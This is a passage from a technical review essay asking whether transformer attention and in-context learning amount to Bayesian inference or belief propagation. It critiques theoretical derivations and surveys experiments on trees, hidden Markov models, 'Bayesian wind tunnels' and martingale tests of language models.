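Wu and Tu use mean-field inference, which keeps a separate distribution for each hidden variable. Write $Q_i(a)$ for the probability that word $i$ has label $a$, and $A_{ij}$ for the probability that it depends on word $j$. The updates are

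$$A_{ij}\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{a,b}Q_i(a)\,T_{ab}\,Q_j(b)\Big),$$

$$Q_i(a)\propto\exp\Big(S_{w_i,a}+\sum_{j\ne i}\sum_b\big[A_{ij}T_{ab}+A_{ji}T_{ba}\big]Q_j(b)\Big).$$

Both the pointer update and the label update use softmax. If we factor $T$ as $UV^\top$, the exponent in the pointer update becomes a dot product between a query, made with $U$, and a key, made with $V$. The term with $A_{ij}$ in the label update is then a weighted average of values.

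The term with $A_{ji}$ has no counterpart in ordinary attention. It carries information to word $i$ from the words that depend on it. To remove it, Wu and Tu assume that $T$ is symmetric and conclude that $A$ is too, which would merge the two terms. This doesn't follow, because softmax normalises each word's weights separately. Suppose a sentence has three words, the score between the first two is 1, and the scores for the other pairs are 0. The first word's weight on the third is then 0.269, while the third word's weight on the first is 0.5. Even with symmetric scores, the correct mean-field update uses $A$ plus its transpose. The error affects only the comparison with transformers, since the original updates keep both terms.

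A standard transformer differs from the model in several other ways:

- The model uses the same matrix for keys and values, and another for both queries and outputs. Wu and Tu warn that tying keys to values in an ordinary transformer can reduce its performance on some tasks.
- All layers share their weights, since each is another round of inference on the same distribution.
- There is no FFN. A variant with hidden variables for the topics of a text might serve a similar purpose.
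- Instead of a residual stream and layer normalisation, the model adds the original word scores again in each round and applies a softmax to the labels.
- No word can attend to itself.

Wu and Tu compared their model with ordinary transformers in eight tests, averaging five runs for each. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the hidden words, and lower is better. The other scores are percentages, where higher is better.

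| Task and dataset | Measure | Transformer | Wu and Tu's model |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Filling in hidden words, Penn Treebank | Perplexity | 58.4 | 62.9 |
| Filling in hidden words, BLLIP | Perplexity | 101.9 | 123.2 |
| Tagging parts of speech, Penn Treebank | Accuracy | 96.4 | 96.3 |
| Tagging parts of speech, Universal Dependencies | Accuracy | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Finding names, CoNLL-2003 | F1 score | 74.0 | 75.5 |
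| Judging sentiment, two classes | Accuracy | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| Judging sentiment, five classes | Accuracy | 40.1 | 42.8 |
| Interpreting new combinations, COGS | Sentences correct | 82.1 | 84.6 |

On most tasks, Wu and Tu's best model had between a fifth and a half as many parameters as the best transformer, so its results on tagging and classification are impressive. But it did worse on both tests of word prediction, the task closest to what language models do. The datasets were also small, with roughly 10,000 to 60,000 training sentences, and Wu and Tu report that the model does much worse than the transformer on datasets of more than 100,000. They suspect that the missing FFN is partly responsible. The two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the cause, but the parts of a transformer that this derivation leaves out evidently matter.

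In principle, the pointers give the model a clear grammatical interpretation. After training, the inferred dependencies only partly matched human intuition, which is also true of attention patterns in ordinary transformers.

### Belief propagation on an unknown graph

The derivation in *Neural expectation-maximization and meta-models* uses belief propagation itself, in its max-product form. Each token has a hidden vector $z_i$, and factors link pairs of them. The derivation approximates the logarithm of each message by a parabola around its peak. The peak of a sum of parabolas is the average of their peaks, weighted by how sharply each one curves. Two messages that peak at 0 and 10 with curvatures 1 and 3, for instance, combine to a peak at 7.5. If the curvature is also the same in every direction, then

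$$\hat z_i=\frac{\sum_j c_{ji}\,\hat z_{ji}}{\sum_j c_{ji}},$$

where $\hat z_{ji}$ is the peak of the message from $j$ to $i$ and $c_{ji}$ is its curvature.

This has the form of attention, but the paper sets $c_{ji}=e^{q_i\cdot k_j}$ and $\hat z_{ji}=W_V\hat z_j$ because attention uses those quantities, not because the factors imply them. So the graphical model gives the weighted average, but the paper takes the exponential weights, and therefore the softmax, from the transformer. The equation for the peaks also lacks BP's exclusions, as does any attention head.

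The paper extends the analogy to depth by treating each layer as a round of EM, in which the next layer's weights are a better estimate of the model's parameters. The equations use the correct output $y$ to choose these weights. A trained transformer doesn't have $y$ when it makes a prediction, and its weights are the same for every input. The difference between two layers' weights could still resemble an EM step on average, but the derivation doesn't show this.

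As evidence, the paper clusters the final-layer vectors of four language models. The words in phrases such as "cleaned up" joined early, and the special token used for classification joined last, as one might expect if it represented a root cause. But almost any account on which related words have similar vectors would also predict that the words in such phrases join early. A more direct test, which the paper leaves to future work, would compare attention patterns with the graph in an artificial task where the graph is known.

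*Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs* (2026) takes causal self-attention as given and adds a probabilistic model to it. The embeddings become random variables generated one after another from hidden noise, and the model reduces to the ordinary deterministic layer as the noise goes to zero. This defines a joint distribution over embeddings and can be useful for studying stability. It doesn't explain where the attention formula comes from, because the model already includes it.

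### A proof that assumes Bayes' rule

Yang works at a much more general level, with an arbitrary hidden variable $\theta$, an observation $o$, a prior $\pi(\theta)$ and a likelihood $\ell(o\mid\theta)$. An update rule $u(\theta\mid o)$ assigns probabilities to $\theta$ after the observation. When the variables are discrete, the "Bayes joint semantics" condition is

$$p(o)\,u(\theta\mid o)=\pi(\theta)\,\ell(o\mid\theta),\qquad p(o)=\sum_{\theta}\pi(\theta)\,\ell(o\mid\theta).$$

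Dividing both sides by $p(o)$ gives Bayes' rule, so any update that meets the condition is the posterior. For rain given wet grass in the garden example, the condition requires $0.4054\,u=0.1854$, the same calculation that gave the posterior of 0.457. The condition therefore already assumes the conclusion. The rest of the argument is a standard uniqueness result that extends it to continuous variables, where the posterior is unique except on a set of observations with probability zero.

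Yang's formal description of a transformer block includes queries, keys, values, attention and an FFN, but these steps form the likelihood $\ell$, which produces an observation from the hidden variable. The update $u$ is a separate component, and the theorem doesn't require those steps to compute it. We could replace attention with a lookup table and the proof would still work. This is also why the result holds at any depth, which Yang presents as a notable corollary. The theorem therefore doesn't establish the abstract's claim that a transformer's forward computation is a Bayesian update.

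Yang proves separately that softmax weights are positive and sum to one, which makes them a probability distribution, but not necessarily the right one. Yang acknowledges this and says that showing attention with particular weight matrices meets the condition is a substantial open problem.

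## Do transformers learn belief propagation from data with a known structure?

Yang's proof leaves open whether particular weights perform Bayesian updates, which experiments can test more directly. When the training data come from a known probabilistic model, small transformers often come close to the right posteriors, and researchers can often recover beliefs from the activations. But none of the studies below changes a belief or message inside a trained network and shows that the network then uses it as BP would. In the best-understood case, attention follows a different rule from BP.

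The garden example shows why these findings are separate:

- The network matches the right output if it gives rain a probability of 0.457 when the grass is wet.
- The posterior is decodable if a probe, a simple model trained on the network's activations, can recover the 0.457 from them.
- The network carries out the algorithm if overwriting the activations that seem to hold a message changes the later beliefs by the amount BP predicts.

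Coppola's experiment on two-variable graphs tested only the outputs.

### Data from a tree

In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) compared trained transformers with belief propagation. They generated sequences from a tree of symbols, each with four possible values. Each symbol produces a pair of children, with probabilities given by a fixed random table. After four generations the tree has 16 leaves, and the network sees only these.

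Each of the 16 possible pairs of children has exactly one parent, so anyone who knows the table can work back from the leaves to the root with certainty. To make the problem probabilistic, Garnier-Brun and colleagues removed some of the upper structure. At filtering level $k$, each of the $2^k$ symbols in generation $k$ depends on the root separately, rather than coming in correlated pairs. At $k=0$ the tree is intact, and at $k=4$ the leaves are independent given the root. For any $k$ above 0, the leaves no longer determine the root.

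The network had four layers with one attention head each, 128 numbers per token and 2,048 ReLU neurons per FFN, or about 2.3 million weights in total. Each token could attend to tokens on both sides. The network was trained to predict the root in one task and a single hidden leaf in the other. The training labels gave only the correct symbol, not probabilities.

With enough data, the networks reached BP's accuracy on both tasks. Their probabilities also came close to BP's, including in the filtered versions, where the labels did not contain the correct probabilities.

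In their most informative comparison, Garnier-Brun and colleagues tested networks trained on the full tree on filtered sequences, and vice versa. BP that assumes the wrong tree is suboptimal on such data, and the networks matched its accuracy. So they had learned something close to the posterior for their own training distribution, including the errors it produces on other data. In the hidden-leaf task, the networks' probabilities still correlated strongly with BP's on sequences of random symbols, though with more scatter. There are about 4.3 billion possible sequences and the largest training set for this task had 262,144, so the network can't have memorised the answers.

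This is much stronger evidence than accuracy alone, but it is still only about the network's outputs. The calculation on the full tree is also fairly simple. If one leaf is hidden, each of its four possible values determines the whole tree above it, so the posterior is the probabilities of four complete trees, scaled to sum to one. A network could compute this with or without passing messages. The filtered trees are a better test because the right answer requires summing over possible roots.

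The networks learned the tree from the bottom up. Early in training, their predictions were closest to BP's on the most heavily filtered tree. They then moved towards BP's predictions on trees with progressively more structure restored. Meanwhile, accuracy on filtered test data fell because the networks had begun to rely on long-range correlations missing from that data.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues also found that, in networks trained to fill in hidden leaves on the full tree, early layers mostly attended to close neighbours and later layers to larger blocks, matching the tree's structure. They then trained small probes, with 64 hidden neurons, to predict a leaf's ancestors from its vector at each layer. After n layers, the probes were accurate for ancestors up to about n generations above the leaf and less accurate for higher ones. This pattern held when they trained the probes on only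 the first and last positions. In a network trained on filtered data, the probes could not accurately predict the ancestors above the cut.

These probes recovered the identities of ancestors, which the leaves determine on the full tree, so a network that looked up each pair's parent in a table, without representing any probabilities, would give the same result. The linear map in *A theory of platonic representations in language models* is better evidence that a network represents probabilities, because it predicted BP's messages themselves.

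Standard BP needs eight rounds to go up and down a tree with four generations, but the network has only four layers. Garnier-Brun and colleagues describe a set of weights that avoids the downward pass. Each token holds 28 numbers, including a four-by-four table that can record how well each value of a hidden leaf fits each value of its current ancestor. The layers update this table on the way up. The researchers say this construction proves that four layers suffice but doesn't exactly explain what the trained network does. Networks with three layers identified the root nearly as well, so one layer per generation isn't necessary. The researchers didn't intervene on the activations.

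### Beliefs about a hidden state

The factor graph of a hidden Markov model (HMM) is a chain of hidden states that produce the visible symbols. To predict the next symbol we need only the messages that travel forward along the chain. If $\eta$ is the list of probabilities for the current state, and $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ and producing symbol $x$, then the belief after seeing $x$ is

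$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\sum_j(\eta\,T^{(x)})_j}.$$

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) asked in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* whether a transformer trained only to predict the next symbol represents the belief $\eta$. Their first process, Mess3, has three states and three symbols. The transformer had four layers with one small attention head each, 64 numbers per position in its residual stream, and about 140,000 weights. They ran every possible sequence of up to ten symbols, the longest it could read, through the transformer and fitted a linear regression from the residual stream to the correct belief.

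A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, and the correct beliefs for Mess3 form a fractal there. The regression recovered this fractal from the final layer with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. A regression fitted on 20% of the sequences worked almost as well on the rest. With the beliefs shuffled among the sequences, the regression mapped everything to the middle of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of fitting 64 numbers to points in a plane.

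For Mess3, however, the probabilities of the next symbol determine the belief exactly. Any network that predicts well must therefore contain information about the belief in its last layer, although a linear regression may not be able to recover it.

Their second process is a better test. It repeatedly produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. Once we know where in the cycle we are, the first bit doesn't affect our prediction of the second, but we have to remember it to predict the third. An observer can have 36 distinct beliefs about the process's state, and many of them imply the same next-bit probabilities. Shai and colleagues found that distances between beliefs in the network's representation matched distances between the correct beliefs ($R^2=0.95$) much better than they matched distances between next-bit predictions ($R^2=0.31$), so the network had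 kept information that it didn't need to predict the next bit.

This result required combining the activations of all the layers, because no single layer contained the full belief in linear form. That makes it harder to locate the input to an update. Shai and colleagues also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the same task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so the linear form comes from training and good prediction doesn't require it. They say they had not tested whether the network uses these representations for Bayesian updates.

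### How attention departs from step-by-step updating

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied that question with even smaller networks in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. They trained networks with one layer, one or two heads and about 50,000 weights on Mess3, varying how quickly the state changes and how reliably each symbol reveals it.

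A one-layer network can't apply the HMM rule step by step. Attention reads only the embeddings of the symbols, so whatever belief the network forms at position 5 never reaches position 6. Each position has to start again from the symbols. Piotrowski and colleagues worked out a formula for what attention could do instead:

$$r_d=\pi+\sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[P(S_d\mid z_s)-\pi\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the belief before any symbols, $S_d$ is the state at position $d$, and $z_s$ is the symbol at position $s$. Each symbol shifts the belief as much as it would if it were the only symbol, and attention adds up the shifts.

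One of their settings makes a state persist with probability 0.7 and produce its own symbol with probability 0.6. The formula and the exact rule then give the following probabilities for state A when the network sees nothing but A's symbol:

| Symbols seen | Exact belief | Sum of separate shifts |
|---|---:|---:|
| One | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Two | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| Three | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| A very long run | 0.818 | 0.926 |

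The exact rule adds the evidence from each new symbol in log-odds, so the same evidence moves the probability less as the probability approaches 1. The formula adds changes in probability, so its result can exceed 1. With the settings that Shai and colleagues used, where states persist longer and symbols reveal more, the formula gives 1.29 after two symbols.

In the trained networks, the activations after attention formed the fractal that the formula predicts, which is visibly different from the fractal of correct beliefs. The FFN then transformed the activations to closely match the correct beliefs. The formula fit the activations well when a state produced its own symbol with probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and the fit gradually worsened outside that range.

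The theory also predicts that, in the example, a symbol's influence will shrink by a factor of 0.55 with each step into the past, and that the attention weights will shrink at the same rate whatever the symbols are. Piotrowski and colleagues found this pattern. They also found that the vectors that attention moves for a given symbol all point the same way, as predicted. They couldn't explain why the embeddings at the first two positions had the wrong sign.

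Their most convincing test varied the number of attention heads. If the state changes often enough, a symbol's influence should switch sign with every step, since a state that was likely one step ago is now unlikely. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't produce this pattern, but two heads with opposite effects can. In this case, networks with one head failed to form the correct fractal, and networks with two heads succeeded. Because the prediction could have been wrong, this is better evidence about the mechanism than a successful probe.

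They didn't overwrite beliefs in the activations, but we already know part of what that would show in a one-layer network. Changing the belief at position 5 would not affect the belief at position 6, whereas under the HMM rule the change would carry forward. These networks therefore compute approximately the right posteriors without passing messages along the chain. They also divide the work differently from Coppola's account, in which attention only fetches beliefs and the FFN adds their log-odds. Here attention does much of the combining, by a rule that is only roughly right, and the FFN corrects the result.

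Deeper networks could pass beliefs from one position to another, though with $L$ layers they can take at most $L$ such steps in sequence.

### Bayesian wind tunnels

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) make the boldest experimental claim, that small transformers perform exact Bayesian inference. They call a task a "Bayesian wind tunnel" if it has a known posterior and far too many possible cases for a network to memorise.

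One of their tasks is a code that replaces each of 20 symbols with a different one. The network sees some of the replacements and has to predict the next. The correct posterior gives equal probability to every symbol that hasn't yet appeared as a replacement, so after 16 examples, four options remain with probability 0.25 each, which is an entropy, or uncertainty, of 2 bits. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters had an average entropy error of 0.003 bits.

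In another task, each sequence came from a new random HMM with five states and five symbols, and began with a description of that HMM. A transformer of about the same size had an average error of 0.000075 bits on sequences with 20 predictions, the length used in training. The error rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 predictions and 0.029 bits at 50. The experiments also covered linear regression and the recall of stored pairs, and compared transformers with Mamba, an LSTM and an MLP. Mamba and the LSTM carry a memory of fixed size from one position to the next. The MLP receives the whole sequence at once and has neither attention nor memory.

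| Architecture | Code: entropy error (bits) | HMM: entropy error (bits) | Recall: accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | At chance |

These results show that transformers can learn accurate posteriors for cases they have never seen, but they are weaker evidence that transformers use a particular algorithm. The code task only requires crossing off the symbols already used and giving the rest equal scores, and the LSTM did this about as well as the transformer. On the HMM task, the one closest to BP, Mamba, which doesn't use attention, did better than the transformer.

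The transformer's HMM error is 0.000075 bits in the main result but 0.049 bits in the comparison, about 650 times larger, even though the two models are nearly the same size (2.68 and 2.7 million parameters). Agarwal and colleagues explain the gap only by saying that the first model was optimised for the task. They also describe the task as predicting the next symbol in one place and the hidden state in another. This matters because training on hidden states teaches the network to report beliefs directly, whereas it would have to discover them if trained on symbols.

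Entropy is also a weak measure on its own, since a prediction of 0.7 and 0.3 has the same entropy as one of 0.3 and 0.7. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this and compare the full distributions too. In the code task, the network's predictions were accurate but not exact, with an average of 2.7% of the probability in the wrong place when a symbol appeared for the first time. For the HMM task, they report an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.00011 and a total variation distance of 0.018, both of which measure the difference between distributions. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.00011 allows a total variation distance of at most 0.0074, so the two figures can't both be right if they are averages over the same predictions.

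They did intervene on the networks, mainly by removing parts. In the code task, removing any one layer increased the error more than tenfold, and one head in the first layer mattered far more than the others. On the HMM task, a version trained without attention in its last two layers had an error of only 0.0016 bits at 20 predictions but 1.79 bits at 50. Such tests show that a network needs a component, but not what the component computes. A more specific test for the code task would edit the activations that seem to mark a symbol as used, then check whether that symbol's probability spreads evenly over the remaining symbols. Their probes decoded the entropy of the posterior, a single number that doesn't specify which options are likely.

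Agarwal and colleagues take the smooth rise in error on longer sequences as strong evidence of a recursive algorithm that works the same way at every position. But a network with nine layers can't make 50 updates one after another, so it must either combine many steps in parallel or rely mainly on recent symbols. Relying on recent symbols can work well. In the Mess3 example above, a symbol's separate influence falls below 0.5% of its original size after nine steps.

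### When the symbols change their meaning

A follow-up paper, *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026), tested whether transformers can infer which kind of rule produced the data, and found a clear limit. In one task, a function on the numbers 0 to 15 is equally likely to be a rotation, which adds the same amount to every number and wraps around after 15, or an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. Any first example fits some rotation, so the probability of a rotation stays at 0.5. If a second example fits the same rotation, the odds become 15 to 1 and the probability rises to 0.938. If a third also fits, it rises to 0.995.

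With ordinary number tokens, a transformer with 2.8 million parameters had an average entropy error of 0.12 bits. When each sequence instead used new arbitrary labels for the numbers, with a key at the start that showed their order, the error was 1.28 bits. A network with 316 million parameters did hardly better, at 1.17 bits, and training a 25-million-parameter network for more than three times as long didn't help either.

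When the arbitrary labels kept the same meaning throughout training, the error was only 0.009 bits, so arbitrary labels alone did not cause the failure. In the failing case, replacing the key with a wrong one or deleting it made no difference, so the network was not using it. A separate network learned to translate labels into numbers with 100% accuracy, but another that had to translate and then add reached only 18.6%, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

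Dalal and colleagues also tried rules that don't depend on the order of the numbers, such as a function that undoes itself. If it sends 3 to 7, it also sends 7 to 3. Recognising this requires only matching symbols, and the network's error was 0.009 bits even when every sequence used new labels.

Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whatever we call the numbers. The networks evidently learned to compute particular posteriors when training could teach them the necessary calculation, rather than learning a general procedure for weighing hypotheses. This is evidence against a broad reading of the earlier wind-tunnel results, though networks with more varied training might not fail in the same way.

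### Which posterior has the network learned?

Different beliefs can lead to the same prediction, so even a perfect match on the next symbol can leave it unclear what the underlying belief is. Suppose one observer is sure that a coin is fair, and another thinks it has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Both give the next toss a 0.5 chance of heads. After one head, the first observer still gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the following toss, while the second gives it a probability of 1.

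In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) use this kind of difference to recover a network's implied beliefs. "Bayes-filtered transformer" is their term for a transformer trained on sequences that each come from a hidden task, such as a coin with an unknown bias. They have the network continue a prompt many times and estimate the task from each long continuation. For the coin, the estimate is the fraction of heads. A network with the first observer's beliefs would produce fractions near 0.5, and one with the second's would produce only 0 and 1. The distribution of the estimates approximates the posterior, or the prior if the prompt is empty.

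One test used a transformer trained on flips of coins whose biases were distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The estimates of the bias closely followed the correct posterior, with a mean of 0.176, for a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, and the uniform prior for an empty prompt.

The method also reproduced a surprising earlier finding about transformers trained on a fixed collection of tasks. The correct prior covers only those tasks, and transformers trained on a small collection behave as if they had that prior. Those trained on a large enough collection behave as if new tasks were possible too, even though this makes them worse at predicting their training data. With a collection of intermediate size, a network can first move towards the broader prior and later specialise. Aswadi and colleagues found these effects in simple urn draws, linear regression and Markov chains. A transformer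 can therefore produce sensible posteriors for a prior that differs from the one behind its data, and the prior can change during training.

The method still tests behaviour, because it uses only the tokens the network generates, but it shows that comparing whole continuations can reveal more than comparing single predictions. It also relies on an assumption that a trained network may satisfy only roughly, for example that the order of the coin tosses in its continuations carries no information.

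### Learning the network from examples

In most of these experiments, the structure stays the same throughout training. *Transformers Simulate MLE for Sequence Generation in Bayesian Networks* (2025) studies a different task, in which the transformer must learn a Bayesian network's probabilities from the prompt. The prompt contains complete samples from the network, and the transformer generates a new sample one variable at a time. The benchmark is the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), which for each variable is the frequency of its values among the prompt samples whose parent values match those in the new sample.

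A transformer that matched this benchmark would be reproducing the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), which is not Bayesian inference in the usual sense. If the prompt describes three mornings with rain and no sprinkler, and the grass was wet on all three, the MLE of the probability of wet grass on another such morning is 1. With a uniform prior over that probability, a Bayesian would estimate 0.8. The task also doesn't require belief propagation, because the transformer has already generated a variable's parents by the time it reaches that variable, so there is nothing to sum out. It only needs to find the samples with the same parent values and average their outcomes, which attention is well suited to do.

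A model has to infer how two variables are related if they never appear together in its training data. Suppose the probability of rain is 0.7 when it is cloudy, and the probability of wet grass is 0.9 with rain and 0.1 without it. If every training text mentions either clouds and rain or rain and wet grass, the model can't find the probability of wet grass given clouds by counting. It has to add the cases with and without rain, which gives $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.1=0.66$. *Why think step by step?* (2023) connects reasoning to this kind of local experience in its subtitle, *Reasoning emerges from the locality of experience*.

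A language model could write out the intermediate step, generating a statement about rain and then one about the grass. Over many runs, its answers would average 0.66. That would be a sound way to estimate the probability, but it wouldn't show that a single forward pass runs BP, because the text would carry the information from one step to the next.

### From small models to language models

Small models can refute general claims more easily than they can support them. One well-understood network that computes good posteriors without BP, such as the one-layer networks trained on Mess3, is enough to show that accurate predictions don't imply BP. A small model that does learn BP shows only that training can produce it when the data consist entirely of one suitable task. Language models train on a huge mixture of tasks, and for most text nobody can calculate the right posterior.

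Some differences of scale would also remain even with more computing power. Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states, and their networks had more than enough dimensions to represent the full belief. They point out that for natural language, or even a realistic board game, a complete belief would need more dimensions than the residual stream has. A language model would have to compress the belief, and their theory doesn't yet predict which parts it would keep.

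Agarwal and colleagues argue that a model that can't perform Bayesian inference in a wind tunnel can't do it in natural language either. That doesn't follow, because success depends on training as well as architecture. The same network that failed with changing labels might have learned to handle them from different data. Nor does a small model's success show that large models will succeed. When Dalal and colleagues gave their tasks to leading language models, the answers shifted with the evidence in roughly the right direction, but the errors were about 55 times larger than those of the small network trained for the tasks. The researchers could see only the five most likely tokens or a few samples for each answer, so they treat the gap as an indication of direction rather than a precise measurement.

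## Do a language model's probabilities fit a single probabilistic model?

Nobody can calculate the right posterior for most text, so instead of comparing a language model's predictions with it, we can check them against one another. If they all come from a single probabilistic model, they have to satisfy certain rules, whatever that model is. For instance, the probabilities of rain and of no rain have to add up to 1.

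A next-token predictor's probabilities automatically fit a single joint distribution over texts, defined by the chain rule. Young, Chen and You (2023) point out in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* that this is true even of an untrained model. However, that distribution covers strings of words, not the events they describe. Suppose a model nearly always continues "The probability of rain tomorrow is" with "0.7", and "The probability of no rain tomorrow is" with "0.6". The beliefs these answers express are incoherent because the two probabilities add up to 1.3, but the distribution over text is still coherent because the prompts are different strings.

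### In-context learning as inference

The best-known argument for treating a language model's behaviour as inference in a single probabilistic model concerns in-context learning, where a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a prompt containing "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ending with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish".

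In their theory, every training document has a hidden concept $\theta$, such as the usual pattern of a short biography. The concept sets the transition probabilities of an HMM, which then produces the text. To predict the rest of a document well, a model has to infer the concept from the part it has seen. Given a prompt, it averages over the concepts that could have produced it:

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\theta,\text{prompt})\,p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})\,d\theta.$$

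This is the posterior predictive distribution. Suppose there are only two concepts, one in which a nationality follows a name and one in which an occupation does, with prior probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. If each example is five times as likely under the first concept as under the second, the first concept's probability rises to 0.74 after two examples and 0.93 after three. The examples are evidence about which of the model's existing concepts applies, and add nothing to what it has learned about nationalities.

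A prompt like this is an unusual document, because biographies don't usually go from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, the most likely output is still the right one, as long as each example favours the right concept by more than the unnatural joins between examples can count against it. If some concepts are too similar for this condition to hold, the error still falls as the examples get longer.

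The proof assumes that the language model has learned the distribution of its training data exactly, so it is a theorem about that distribution and would apply to any other system that had learned it. In experiments on artificial data of this kind, both transformers and LSTMs learned in context. Larger models did so more accurately than smaller ones with the same training loss. The theory can't explain this difference, because it assumes that every model fits the distribution perfectly.

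Dalal and Misra's *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) extends the Bayesian account to all text generation. They imagine a table with a row for every possible prompt and a column for every token, where each row gives the probabilities of the next token. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of 8,000 tokens, the table would have $50{,}000^{8000}$ rows, so a language model can only approximate it. They treat the approximation learned in training as a prior and the prompt as evidence that updates it.

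For a choice between two labels, they use a Beta prior, which acts like a stock of imaginary examples. If the prior is worth $\alpha$ examples of a new label and $\beta$ of the old one, and the new label appears in $x$ of the prompt's $n$ examples, its predicted probability is

$$\frac{\alpha+x}{\alpha+\beta+n}.$$

With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=9$, the new label's probability starts at 0.1 and reaches 0.55 after ten examples that all use it. Dalal and Misra also prove that a mixture of such priors, extended to many tokens, can approximate any continuous bounded prior.

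This flexibility makes the account hard to test, since many patterns of gradual adaptation will fit some prior. In this account, the model first uses the prompt to find the nearest familiar prompts, which supply the prior, and then uses the same prompt as evidence, so the prompt may count twice. The mathematics also assumes that averaging two prompts' embeddings averages their next-token probabilities. A transformer's final softmax alone breaks this assumption. If one vector gives a token log-odds of 0 and another gives it 4, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.982, which average 0.741, but the average vector gives a probability of 0.881.

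### The martingale test

The formula for the two labels makes one testable prediction, that the order of the examples shouldn't matter, because it depends only on how many examples have each label. A sequence is exchangeable if every reordering of it is equally likely, as with repeated tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown. De Finetti proved that, under mild conditions, anyone who treats an infinite sequence as exchangeable predicts it as if performing Bayesian inference about some hidden $\theta$, with the observations independent given $\theta$.

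Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, test a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property. After $n$ observations, the prediction for the next one has to equal the prediction for any later one:

$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid z_{1:n})=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid z_{1:n}).$$

To get the prediction on the right, the model generates the observations in between and makes its prediction, repeats this many times, and averages the results. Suppose a Bayesian with a uniform prior has seen three heads in four tosses, and so gives heads a probability of 0.667 on the fifth. If the fifth toss is heads, the prediction for the sixth will be 0.714, and if it is tails, 0.571. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to 0.667. Imagining a toss provides no information about the coin, so it can't change the prediction on average.

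A language model might instead give 0.8 after an imagined head and 0.6 after an imagined tail, for an average of 0.733. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination", because the model has changed its prediction using only its own output. They give the example of a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to fill in the rest before deciding whether to stop early. If the property fails, the answer can depend on the order in which the model fills in the patients' results.

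Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They had each model continue a sequence many times, then checked whether statistics of the continuations fell within the range expected from a reference Bayesian model.

- After 50 coin tosses, most models passed on continuations of 25 tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception. On continuations of 100 tosses, failures were more frequent.
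- After 100 numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on continuations of 50 numbers.
- After 80 short descriptions of patients, each with or without a symptom and a disease, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated from the Bayesian reference.

They also measured how quickly the models' uncertainty about a coin's bias shrank with more data. It shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, while Mistral-7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to that rate. They suggest that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, could explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on coin tosses.

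Falck and colleagues conclude that their experiments falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. The failures on long continuations are the weakest evidence because, as the researchers point out, small errors accumulate. A 1% chance of error at each step becomes a 63% chance of at least one error over 100 steps. The failures on numbers and patients are harder to dismiss, although the experiments were small and artificial and the models are now old.

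The test also applies only to Bayesians who treat the data as exchangeable. Someone who suspects that a list of zeros and ones alternates will expect the next two entries to differ, and so will fail the test even if they follow Bayes' rule exactly. Fifty irregular tosses would rule out that pattern, but a model trained on internet text might reasonably consider many others. The theory of Xie and colleagues doesn't treat the examples in a prompt as strictly exchangeable either, since under an HMM they depend on one another. The order of examples also mattered in their experiments.

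### Bayesian on average?

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models aren't exact Bayesian predictors for exchangeable data. They ask how much the deviation costs in log loss, which is the penalty a predictor pays for giving a low probability to what happens next. Let $b$ be the Bayesian prediction, $q^g$ the model's prediction when it reads the examples in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of its predictions over orders. Then

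$$\mathbb E_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q^g)=\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J,\qquad J\ge 0,$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $J$ is the cost of using one order instead of averaging. For example, suppose the right probability is 0.7, and the model gives 0.6 for one order of the examples and 0.8 for the other. The average is exactly right, and using a single order costs 0.036 bits per prediction.

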